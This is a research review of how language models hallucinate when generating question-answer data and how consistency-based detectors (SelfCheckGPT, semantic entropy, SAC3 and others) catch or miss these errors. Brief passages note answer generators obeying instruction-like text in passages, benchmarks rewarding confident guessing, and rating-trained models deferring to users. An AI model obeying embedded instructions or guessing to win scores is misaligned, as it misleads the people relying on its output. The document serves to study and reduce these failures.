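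If the generator writes the question first, the passage may not contain an answer. After writing "Why did Kolb choose a steel arch?", it must either state that the passage gives no reason or invent one. It can also answer a sound question incorrectly, as with question (f). Alimaskina and colleagues found that, in the separate answering step, answer generators may follow text in the passage that looks like an instruction.

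Lovin's experiment gives some evidence that a model writes more faithful questions when it chooses the source text first. The basic prompt only asked for questions. A second prompt told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to select sentences that could form an answer, write a question based only on them, and then write the answer. With the second prompt, average faithfulness for single-industry questions rose from 6.17 to 7.25 out of 10 in multiple-choice format and from 5.68 to 7.12 in free-text format. The gains were smaller for questions that combined two industries.

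The change of order may not explain all of the improvement, because the second prompt also asked for realistic and specific questions. Each average covers only 64 questions, scored by a language model. Adding sample questions to the prompt then raised the two single-industry scores to 9.45 and 8.75, a bigger improvement than the second prompt had made.

Alimaskina and colleagues recommend giving the generator a particular sentence or verified fact to ask about, rather than letting it choose the topic. This spreads the questions more evenly over the text, but a question tied to one sentence may miss connections between sentences. For example, question (f) needs both the year the ferry started and the year the bridge opened, which are in different sentences.

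### Rewards for guessing

A generator could avoid many of these errors by returning nothing when it has no good question or answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that training and testing discourage models from doing so. Its argument has two parts, one about pretraining and one about what comes after.

The pretraining part compares writing with a simpler task, which is to decide whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do this task if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

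error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible but false ones, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. Both corrections are often small. A person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, and pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model has no information about a group of birthdays, it can only guess whether a given date is right, so its error rate when judging dates is about one half. Twice that is about 1, so, except when it answers "I don't know", nearly every birthday it writes will be wrong.

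Pretrained models make factual errors even if their training text contains none. How often facts appear in that text gives a lower bound on the error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same problem in four older benchmarks. On one of them, MMLU, random guessing earns an average of 0.25 points per question.

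Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If the penalty is t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so a guess with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, compared with 0 for abstaining.

In a later version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple remedy on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers for all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, although its score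 with a one-point penalty for errors rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

This shows that common scoring rules favour guessing, but not that they caused the guessing in existing models. Training experiments come closer to showing that cause. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained, the same reward for expressing uncertainty as for answering correctly. The model then abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one test and 27.5% in another, while its accuracy fell by less than a relative 15%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers, particularly in larger models.

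Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) dispute that incentives are the main cause. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, they argue that hallucination is built into the transformer, the design behind most language models. They say a transformer continues patterns of text and cannot detect internally when it has run out of facts. It must always produce something, and a learned "I don't know" is just another pattern. As evidence, they cite their earlier experiments, which prevented all false answers by using an outside program to check each claim against a structured body of facts and block the claims that failed.

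Those experiments show that an outside check can work, but they don't show that changing rewards can't. Rewards do change how often models abstain, and abstaining can prevent many errors. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each matched the reference descriptions 38.80% of the time, but Llama abstained more and hallucinated in 30.00% of cases, compared with 58.67% for Gemma. Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that incentives can't remove every error is better supported. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a separate mathematical argument that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. It also mentions that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, so training on their ratings might make a model less likely to object to a bad request.

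All of this evidence concerns answering questions, so applying it to writing them is an extrapolation. A source passage supplies facts that the model may never have learned, which makes the pretraining argument less relevant. The argument about guessing still applies when the passage lacks the needed information. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that the usual scoring still rewards a model that can search for guessing when its search finds nothing.

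The best direct evidence comes from the reverse question answering study, where models writing questions used the "IDK" option less than 1% of the time, though they often failed. Some newer models decline much more readily when answering questions. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half of the questions. Such models might also return two good pairs when a prompt requests five, but only if the prompt and the program that reads the output allow fewer.

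## Can a black-box model's own inconsistency reveal its hallucinations?

Self-consistency checks look for hallucinations by prompting a model with the same question several times and comparing its answers, which may differ even if the model rarely outputs "I don't know". A fact that the model learned well, or that appears in its prompt, should come out the same each time, while an invented one should vary. The checks need only text, and they catch some hallucinations. On recent models, though, they do so much less reliably than the first results suggested, and they test the answers in question-answer data far better than the questions.

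The variation comes from how models pick words. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives "footballer" a high probability, so it writes that word almost every time. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so repeated attempts name different ones. A black-box user can't see these probabilities but can see their effect by sampling several answers to the same question. Sampling needs some randomness, which users control with a setting called *temperature*. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely next word, so it gives nearly the same answer every time, whether or not the answer is true.

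### How SelfCheckGPT works

To check a response with SelfCheckGPT, the user sends the same prompt N more times at a higher temperature. A program then compares each sentence of the original response with each of the N new samples. It gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, where a score near 1 means that few samples support the sentence.

Manakul and colleagues tried several ways of making the comparison. The simplest counts words and treats a sentence as suspect if it contains a word that rarely occurs in the samples. BERTScore uses a small language model to measure how similar two sentences are, so it can also match different wordings. In the question-answering version, a program writes multiple-choice questions about the main response, answers them once from that response and once from each sample, and counts the mismatches. The entailment version uses a small model trained to recognize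 entailment and contradiction, and averages the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence.

The last version prompts a language model with a sample and a sentence and asks whether the sample supports the sentence, yes or no. The score is the mean over the samples:

S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

Here x is 0 if the reply is yes, 1 if it is no, and 0.5 if it is unclear.

### The test on biographies

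To test these versions, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. About 40% were entirely wrong, 33% were partly wrong and 27% were accurate. They also drew 20 further samples for each article.

The detection score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that the detector flags. The prompt version scored 93.4 out of 100, compared with 87.5 for the best method using GPT-3's own token probabilities.

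These scores look inflated because 73% of the sentences were false, so a detector that flags sentences at random already scores 73. At finding the accurate sentences, where random scoring gets 27, SelfCheckGPT's prompt version scored 67.1, which beat the best token-probability method's 54.0 but was far below a perfect 100.

The entailment version scored 92.5 for false sentences, almost as high as the prompt version, and doesn't need a large model for the comparisons. A few samples are enough. When Manakul and colleagues ranked whole articles by accuracy, the correlation with human scores was 78 with 20 samples and 76 with 4 (100 is perfect).

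They also replaced the samples with the first paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article. This raised the correlation from 78 to 86, even though one paragraph can't cover everything in an article. The trusted text was better evidence than the model's own samples. Developers who generate question-answer pairs from documents can check them against a text they already have, the source passage.

Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, show how much a detector's score depends on the share of false sentences. They used a newer model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make the comparisons in the prompt version. It scored 93.6 on the same biographies but only 46.9 on a second dataset, where random scoring gets 21.7. On average, fewer than half of the sentences it flagged in the second dataset were false. Errors were even rarer in the question-answer data that Alimaskina and colleagues measured,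 so most of the pairs such a detector flagged there would probably be sound.

FactSelfCheck scores individual facts instead of sentences. A language model breaks the response into facts such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure), and the method looks for each fact in the samples. On the biographies, its best version scored 93.4 for finding false facts, compared with 86.2 when Sawczyn and colleagues derived fact scores from SelfCheckGPT's sentence scores. The two methods were about equally good at finding false sentences.

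Knowing which fact is wrong also helps in correcting the text. Sawczyn and colleagues asked GPT-4o to correct the biographies without an outside source. With no hints, 23% of the sentences it produced were factual. A list of suspect sentences raised this to 25%, and a list of suspect facts raised it to 31%. Fact-level scores should be most useful for long generated answers. For example, "Ines Kolb, an engineer from Graz, designed the bridge" contains three facts, and only one of them is in the passage.

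### Semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT compares samples with a particular response, while *semantic entropy* measures how much the samples differ from each other. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and a 2024 paper in *Nature* applied it to hallucinations on a larger scale, as *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) recounts.

The first step is to sample several answers and group them by meaning, so that "57 years" and "It ran for fifty-seven years" count as the same answer. Typically, two answers go in the same group if each entails the other. If p is the share of samples in a group, the semantic entropy is

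H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the groups. H is 0 if all the samples mean the same thing, and it reaches its maximum, ln N, if all N samples differ.

The counting version needs only text, while the original weights each answer by its token probabilities. *SENECA* (2026), a paper on estimating entropy from few samples, therefore classes the counting version as black-box and the original as grey-box.

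### Both scores on the bridge questions

Question (f) asks how many years the ferry ran before the bridge opened, and the generated answer is 47. Suppose a developer samples the answer five more times and gets 57, 57, 57, 57 and 47. Four samples fail to support the stored answer and one supports it, so the SelfCheckGPT score is 4/5, or 0.8. The groups hold 0.8 and 0.2 of the samples, so

H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

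For question (b), "Why did Kolb choose a steel arch?", the model might invent a different reason in each of the five samples. H is then ln 5, about 1.61, the maximum for five samples.

The two scores can disagree:

| Stored answer | Five samples | SelfCheckGPT score | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 (wrong) | 57, 57, 57, 57, 47 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 57 (right) | 57, 57, 57, 57, 47 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 47 (wrong) | 57, 57, 57, 57, 57 | 1.0 | 0 |
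| 47 (wrong) | 47, 47, 47, 47, 47 | 0 | 0 |
| An invented reason for the steel arch | Five other invented reasons | 1.0 | 1.61 |

Semantic entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the question, without using the stored answer. It therefore can't distinguish the first two rows, and it gives the wrong answer in the third row a perfect score. To check an existing pair, a developer also needs to compare the samples with the stored answer. Neither score detects the self-consistent error in the fourth row.

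Five samples are also few for estimating entropy. If a model gives a certain answer one time in ten, there is a 59% chance (0.9 to the power of 5) that five samples will miss it. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that estimates how many different answers the model would eventually give. It multiplies the number of groups by N/(N − n), where N is the number of samples and n is the number of groups with a single member. For the samples in the first row, this gives 2 × 5/4 = 2.5 answers instead of 2. The formula fails when every sample is different, as with the steel arch, because it divides by zero.

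Grouping the answers can also hide differences between them. Instead of testing entailment, Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an *embedding*) and grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough. Two answers that differ by a single digit can have very similar embeddings, so this method could group 47 with 57. When GPT-5.4 read details from handwritten cheques, the standard entropy had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing. A version that uses the degrees of similarity, without grouping the answers, reached 0.77, so the samples apparently did differ in ways that the grouping hid. For numerical answers, it is safer to compare the numbers themselves.

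A model's answers can also vary when none of them is wrong. Pawar and colleagues give the example of asking how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, where 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all accepted answers because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A consistency check will flag correct answers to a vague question like this as hallucinations. That may be acceptable for training data, since vague questions are often worth removing anyway.

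### What to resample, and whether to show the passage

Most of these methods were designed for a user who asks a question and gets an answer. With generated data, the model also wrote the question, and it had the source passage in its prompt. A developer therefore has to decide whether to resample only the answer or the whole question-answer pair, and whether to include the passage in the prompt when resampling.

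Resampling the answer with the passage in the prompt tests whether the passage consistently leads the model to the same answer. This is usually the most useful choice, and it can catch both the bad subtraction in (f) and the invented reasons in (b). It is similar to a round-trip check, but a round-trip check may need only one new answer.

A newer model might answer (b) in all five samples by saying that the passage gives no reason. The semantic entropy would then be 0, although the question is unanswerable. The SelfCheckGPT score would still be 1, because none of the samples supports the reason in the stored answer.

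Hiding the passage tests what the model learned in training. This can make sense for Wikipedia articles, but not for a company's internal documents. No model could have learned when the Harrow Bridge opened, so without the passage its answers to (a) would vary, and the check would reject a sound pair. The check can also accept an unsound pair about a famous subject, because the model may give the same answer from training every time, even if the passage gives a different one.

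Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025) ran the closest experiment on this choice in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*. They wrote 50 questions about an 81-page financial report and had four models answer them with and without the relevant pages. SelfCheckGPT, using BERTScore and ten samples, partly separated the two sets of answers, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.80. So a missing passage makes answers less consistent, but not always enough for SelfCheckGPT to detect.

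Resampling the whole pair is harder to interpret. Given the same passage again, a generator may well produce a question about Kolb instead of the ferry, which doesn't show whether the first pair was correct. Developers usually want that variety. One could extract the facts from many pairs and flag those that appear only once, such as the steel arch. But a true detail that generated pairs seldom include, such as the year the ferry started, might also appear only once. No published tests of this approach seem to exist. Resampling the whole pair without the passage would be pointless because the model would have nothing to write about.

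All of these choices are weak at finding faulty questions, because inconsistency reveals a faulty question only if the question makes the answers vary. Question (e), "Who designed the bridge, which opened in 1968?", has a false premise, but a model with the passage would probably answer "Ines Kolb" every time, so both scores would be 0 and the pair would pass. Question (d), "According to the passage, what happened in 1968?", would also pass.

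### Rebuilding the question from the answer

*InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) checks an answer by having a model reconstruct the question from it. The model first answers the question after seeing several example questions with their answers. The method then reverses the examples so that each answer comes before its question, adds the new answer, and has a model write the matching question. It does this five times, raising the temperature slightly each time. It then compares embeddings of the original and reconstructed questions, and flags the answer as a hallucination if their average similarity is below 0.91.

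In the tests, GPT-3 and two Llama-2 models answered questions about film casts, book authors and dates, and countries' capitals. Llama-2 7B hallucinated in 87% of its film answers. With three models rebuilding the questions, InterrogateLLM detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for SelfCheckGPT. When Llama-2 7B rebuilt its own questions, both methods scored 0.82. The improvement on that task therefore came from having other models rebuild the questions too.

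Film casts suit this method because a list of actors nearly identifies the film. If the model gives the cast of another film, the rebuilt question will probably name that film instead. Yehuda and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well when one answer fits many questions. The answer "57" could belong to thousands of questions, so no model could recover the one about the ferry. A full sentence can make the question too easy to rebuild. A model could easily recover question (f) from "The ferry ran for 47 years before the Harrow Bridge opened", so the check would miss the error.

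Partly false answers can also go undetected. Yehuda and colleagues describe cases in which a model listed the right cast plus one actor who wasn't in the film, and the backward step still recovered the right film. Sometimes a model also rebuilt the correct question from a cast it had invented. For short factual pairs, resampling the answer therefore seems better than rebuilding the question.

### One extra call, or none

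Repeated sampling takes many model calls, so some detectors try to get a similar signal from fewer. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, ask the question only once more, but start the answer with a phrase such as "I am not sure but it could be" or "It must be". A small entailment model then checks whether the new answer contradicts the first.

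With the phrase "I am not sure but it could be", GPT-3 kept about 88% of its correct answers on HotpotQA and 45% of its wrong ones. The method's best AUROC was 0.75 on HotpotQA and 0.74 on NQ-open, compared with 0.73 and 0.68 for SelfCheckGPT with eight samples. But the best phrase was different for each of the two datasets, and "I am not sure but it could be" did slightly worse than SelfCheckGPT on HotpotQA. The paper dates from September 2025 but tests only GPT-3, so it's unclear whether the method works on current models.

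If the service returns some token probabilities, a detector may not need any extra calls. The paper by Moslonka and colleagues has "black-box" in its title, but its method is grey-box in the sense used here because it uses the probabilities of the 15 most likely tokens at each step. From these it calculates the uncertainty at each step, which is 0 bits when one token is certain and 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely. The basic score is the average over the answer. A trained version also considers the steps with the highest uncertainty, and it learns from labelled answers how much weight to give each rank of token.

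On TriviaQA, the trained version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.86 across four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, compared with 0.70 to 0.81 for SelfCheckGPT with ten samples. On a dataset not used in training, the trained version's AUROC fell to 0.65–0.73 but was still higher than SelfCheckGPT's on every model. Most of the benefit came from the first 8 to 10 tokens at each step, so the detector can work with the short token lists that some services provide.

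A developer who gets only text could try to estimate the missing probabilities with another model. Manakul and colleagues tried this with open models, but the results were much worse than with GPT-3's own probabilities, probably because each model writes differently. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) therefore trains the substitute to imitate the black-box model before using it to estimate that model's uncertainty. The training set has 1,000 samples, ten for each of 100 prompts.

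### Results on newer models

In OpenHalDet, the most useful independent comparison, Li and colleagues ran all the detectors on the same answers, with five samples each. On question answering, the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74 for two Llama 3 models but only 0.63 for two Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy scored 0.63 to 0.66 for Llama and 0.59 for Qwen3. Measuring how many words the samples shared worked about as well, at 0.60 to 0.71. On a dataset where models write from retrieved documents, which is closer to generating question-answer pairs from a passage, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.61 to 0.71.

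A check with an AUROC of 0.70 doesn't clean a dataset very well. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs are defective, and the scores of good and bad pairs follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that discards 20% of the good pairs (190) will catch about 46% of the bad ones (23), which lowers the error rate from 5% to 3.4%.

In *BEACON*, Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) try to do better by combining many signals. They call the model 28 to 30 times per question, including ordinary samples, an answer with step-by-step reasoning, and an answer to a reworded version of the question. A classifier then combines 31 measurements of the results, including semantic entropy. The abstract describes the method as using only text, but the full version of the method also uses token probabilities.

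On seven datasets combined, *BEACON* reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy alone, but within single datasets it scored only 0.54 to 0.75. The combined score is probably higher because the share of hallucinated answers ranged from 27% to 85% across datasets, so the classifier could do well partly by recognizing which dataset a question came from. That would not help a developer filtering question-answer pairs from one document collection, so the single-dataset scores are a better guide to the performance to expect.

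*BEACON* did worst on yes/no questions (0.54) and on SQuAD 2.0 (0.56), which includes unanswerable questions. On the unanswerable ones, Mistral-7B consistently made up an answer instead of refusing, and its samples showed no uncertainty. This is a problem for checking generated questions, since unanswerable ones are among the main ones a developer wants to remove. But the tests cover only Mistral-7B, a small, older model that may refuse less often than newer ones.

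Larger and newer models don't seem to solve the problem. Pawar and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on seven datasets, and standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62. The main reason was that the samples often agreed even when they were wrong. For 39% to 99% of the questions with hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset, all samples fell into one group, which makes the entropy exactly 0.

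Token probabilities helped in many of these cases. A score based on them had an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.81 for GPT-5.4, even though the service returned only one candidate for each token. Across all models and datasets, a trained classifier that combined token probabilities with differences in meaning was best or joint best in 11 of 26 comparisons. No method was best in every comparison, and because each dataset had at most 200 questions, many of the differences between methods could be due to chance.

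Temperature also had a large effect, but its direction varied by dataset. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 lowered the combined classifier's average AUROC from 0.70 to 0.46 on a set of ambiguous questions but increased it from 0.63 to 0.71 on HotpotQA. Because a temperature that works on one dataset can fail on another, a developer should label some of their own question-answer pairs to choose it.

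### The cost in model calls

The table gives the number of extra calls per answer and the AUROC on question answering. The scores come from different models and datasets, so only the first two rows are directly comparable.

| Method | Extra calls | AUROC | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 5 | 0.63–0.74 | Li and colleagues |
| Semantic entropy, small open models | 5 | 0.59–0.66 | Li and colleagues |
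| Semantic entropy, GPT-5.4 on text | 10 | 0.48–0.62 | Pawar and colleagues |
| InterrogateLLM, one model, films and books | 5 | 0.71–0.82 | Yehuda and colleagues |
| Second answer after "I am not sure but it could be" | 1 | 0.73–0.74 | Joo and colleagues |
| *BEACON*, within single datasets | 28–30 | 0.54–0.75 | Bera and colleagues |
| Trained score from token probabilities | 0 | 0.65–0.86 | Moslonka and colleagues |

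These counts leave out the comparisons, which small models can often make with little compute. If a large model makes them, the number of calls rises quickly. For a two-sentence answer and 20 samples, the prompt version of SelfCheckGPT needs 20 calls to produce the samples and 40 to compare them with the answer. If the answer contains four facts, the version of FactSelfCheck that checks facts directly against the samples needs about 104 calls: 20 to produce the samples, 4 to extract the facts and 80 to check them.

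*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* estimates that semantic entropy has an overhead of 5 to 10 times the cost of a single answer. This is affordable for a small dataset. The 17,880 pairs that cost $14.34 to write might cost about $140 more to check with ten samples each. But checking a billion pairs would take five billion calls, even with only five samples each.

Using fewer samples usually reduces performance only slightly. In one comparison, Bera and colleagues cut the number of calls from 30 to 5, and the combined AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.78.

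## Which errors do consistency checks miss, and does a second model find them?

Consistency checks miss errors that a model repeats each time it is asked, and faulty questions that get the same answer each time. A second model catches some of the repeated errors, because models are often wrong about different things. But it probably catches few false premises, and even models from different companies share many errors.

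A consistency check can accept a wrong answer and flag a correct one. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of both from ChatGPT. When asked whether pi is smaller than 3.2, ChatGPT gave the same wrong answer every time. When asked about the college a US senator had attended, it answered correctly at temperature 0 but gave several wrong answers at a higher temperature, so a consistency check would have flagged the correct answer. Discarding a correct answer loses the developer one inexpensive question-answer pair, but accepting a repeated wrong answer puts it into the training data.

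### Wrong answers that never vary

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how common self-consistent errors are. Nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered questions from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. For each wrong answer, the researchers sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer, and inconsistent otherwise.

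Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. A consistency check can therefore catch a smaller share of a larger model's errors.

Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on the two types of error separately. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
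| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's own estimate that its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 |

A *probe* is a small classifier that learns from labelled answers to predict, from a model's internal states, whether an answer is correct.

The semantic entropy result is almost true by definition. The researchers selected these errors because all the samples agreed, while the samples for some correct answers differ, so correct answers can have higher semantic entropy than the wrong ones. The other rows are more informative because they suggest that self-consistent errors also resemble correct answers in their token probabilities and, to a lesser extent, in the model's internal states.

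The errors that consistency checks miss are common among confident answers. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), more than 68% of the confident errors of instruction-tuned models persisted through ten resamplings. Some confident errors occur even when the model has the relevant knowledge. In *HACK* (2025), 9% to 43% of such hallucinations came with high certainty.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples, 50 per question, from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often, and was wrong in 36% of the cases where it did. GPQA is very hard, and the models had no source text, so error rates should be much lower for simple questions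 about a passage. Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer for only 56% of the questions tested.

Reasoning before answering seems to make the remaining errors harder to detect. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared models with reasoning mode on and off across five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. A generator that reasons may make fewer errors overall, but resampling will probably catch a smaller share of them.

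### Stable answers to faulty questions

A question can contain an error even when its answer is stable. Question (e) wrongly gives 1968 as the year the bridge opened, but it can pass a consistency check because the designer's name stays the same. A model trained on this pair would learn the correct designer and might also learn the wrong date.

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters are less confident when a question has a false premise. Half of the 1,000 real questions, taken from a Reddit forum, had one. The models' confidence in their answers separated the two halves with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.58. Asking a model directly whether the premises were sound gave 0.43 to 0.67, and classifiers that read its internal states reached 0.69 to 0.78. Wagner did not test repeated sampling, but a model that is equally confident whether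 or not the premise is true will probably be about equally consistent.

Larger models also accept many false premises. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into queries that took the claim for granted to varying degrees. Models including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims with reasoning on, compared with 28% to 55% with little or no reasoning. Some queries were demands for an article supporting the claim, which put more pressure on a model to agree than a typical generated question does. The models were given no source passage. A passage that gives the opening date as 1931 should make the mistake in (e) easier to notice, though it's unclear by how much.

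Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that models rarely rejected a false premise when simply asked the question, but that prompting them to look for false premises made them reject many true ones too. Models doing this check tend to reject any premise they can't confirm. On questions built from Wikidata, Gemini 3 Flash, given the relevant Wikipedia passages, rejected 95% of the false premises and 34% of the true ones. Llama 3 8B rejected 99% of the false premises and 87% of the true ones.

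That tradeoff is bad for a chatbot, since only about 13% of the 100 real user questions that Wang and colleagues sampled had a false premise. It may be acceptable for a developer who filters generated pairs, because losing a third of the sound ones matters little if the generator can write more. But a question can have several premises, and checking each one adds another chance of rejecting a sound pair.

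### How SAC3 works

SAC3 tries to catch repeated errors by changing both the wording of the question and the model that answers it. The procedure has four steps:

1. A model writes several rephrasings of the question (ten in the experiments), and a further prompt removes any that have changed the meaning.
2. The original model answers each rephrasing.
3. A second model answers the original question and each rephrasing.
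4. A model compares each new question-answer pair with the original pair and assigns 0 if they mean the same and 1 if they don't. The method then averages these numbers.

The comparison uses whole question-answer pairs because an answer's meaning depends on its question. For example, answering "No" to "Is 3691 a prime number?" agrees with answering "Yes" to "Does 3691 have factors other than 1 and itself?"

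The full score is

S = S_Q + λ(S_M + S_QM)

S_Q is the average disagreement when the original model answers the rephrasings. S_M is the average when the second model answers the original question, and S_QM is the average when it answers the rephrasings. The weight λ sets how much the second model counts and defaults to 1.

The paper's main example is the prime number 3691. When asked whether it is prime, GPT-3.5 repeatedly said no and gave false factors such as 7 and 13. The same model answered correctly when asked "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?" and when given two other rephrasings. Resampling the original question would give a disagreement score of 0, while S_Q, which compares answers across rephrasings, is 1.

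Zhang and colleagues tested SAC3 on two sets of yes/no questions, one about prime numbers and one about whether a US state had ever had a senator from a particular college. Rephrasing alone reached AUROCs of 0.994 and 0.997, compared with 0.659 and 0.561 for self-consistency. (The paper's introduction gives 97.0% for the senators, but in the results that figure is the accuracy on a set containing only false answers.)

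These scores are weak evidence of how well SAC3 works on ordinary questions. Every number in the first set was prime, so the true answer was always yes, and in the senator set it was always no. If rewording a question about primes makes a model more inclined to say yes, SAC3 would get a near-perfect score even if the model couldn't recognize a prime. The researchers also wrote the false answers themselves rather than using errors the model had made.

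The results on open questions are a better guide. For GPT-3.5's answers, the best AUROCs were 0.880 on HotpotQA and 0.772 on NQ-open, 13.8 and 6.7 percentage points above self-consistency. The second model, Guanaco-33B, contributed about half of the gain on HotpotQA but none of it on NQ-open, where rephrasing alone also reached 0.772.

A second model is of little use when it doesn't answer the question. On the senator set with only false answers, rephrasing caught 97% of them, but using Guanaco as the second model caught just 46%, because it often responded that it had too little information. Rephrasing was also less effective with a stronger model, catching 62% when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5.

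Rephrasing a question can only expose errors that depend on its wording. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that can be corrected by asking an equivalent question from errors that recur however the question is phrased. The proportion of each varies by subject. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that most errors on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, persisted across different prompts, whereas errors on a medical benchmark looked more like random guesses.

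Rephrasing also keeps a false premise intact. "Who was the designer of the bridge that opened in 1968?" is a faithful rewording of question (e), and both models would probably still answer "Ines Kolb". The SAC3 score would then be 0.

### What a second model adds

Consistency checks that use only one model's samples may have little room to improve. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict hallucinations from how strongly each of a model's samples entailed the others. This gave an estimate of the best performance any such method could reach, and the best existing methods were already close to it. Adding a second model's answers raised the estimate, even when the second model was weaker than the first.

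A second model can help because it often doesn't repeat the first model's error. Tan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Llama consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

A second model can only catch errors in the answers it checks, though. To save money, Xue and colleagues designed a two-stage check. It accepts an answer if the first model's samples agree strongly, rejects it if they disagree strongly, and sends only the cases in between to the second model. This saves many calls, but it accepts self-consistent errors without checking them against the second model. A developer who wants to catch those errors should also send at least some of the most consistent answers to the second model.

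The second model can also judge an answer without writing one. An open-weight verifier can read text from a black-box generator, and a developer can then train a probe on the verifier's internal states. Tan and colleagues tested this on self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5-7B had made on science questions:

| Internal states the probe used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote the answers | 0.825 |
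| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-7B combined | 0.879 |

Llama 3.1 70B alone did nearly as well as the combination, so a developer without access to the generator's internal states would have lost very little performance here. The probe requires the verifier to read each answer only once, which takes much less compute than drawing 10 or 20 samples.

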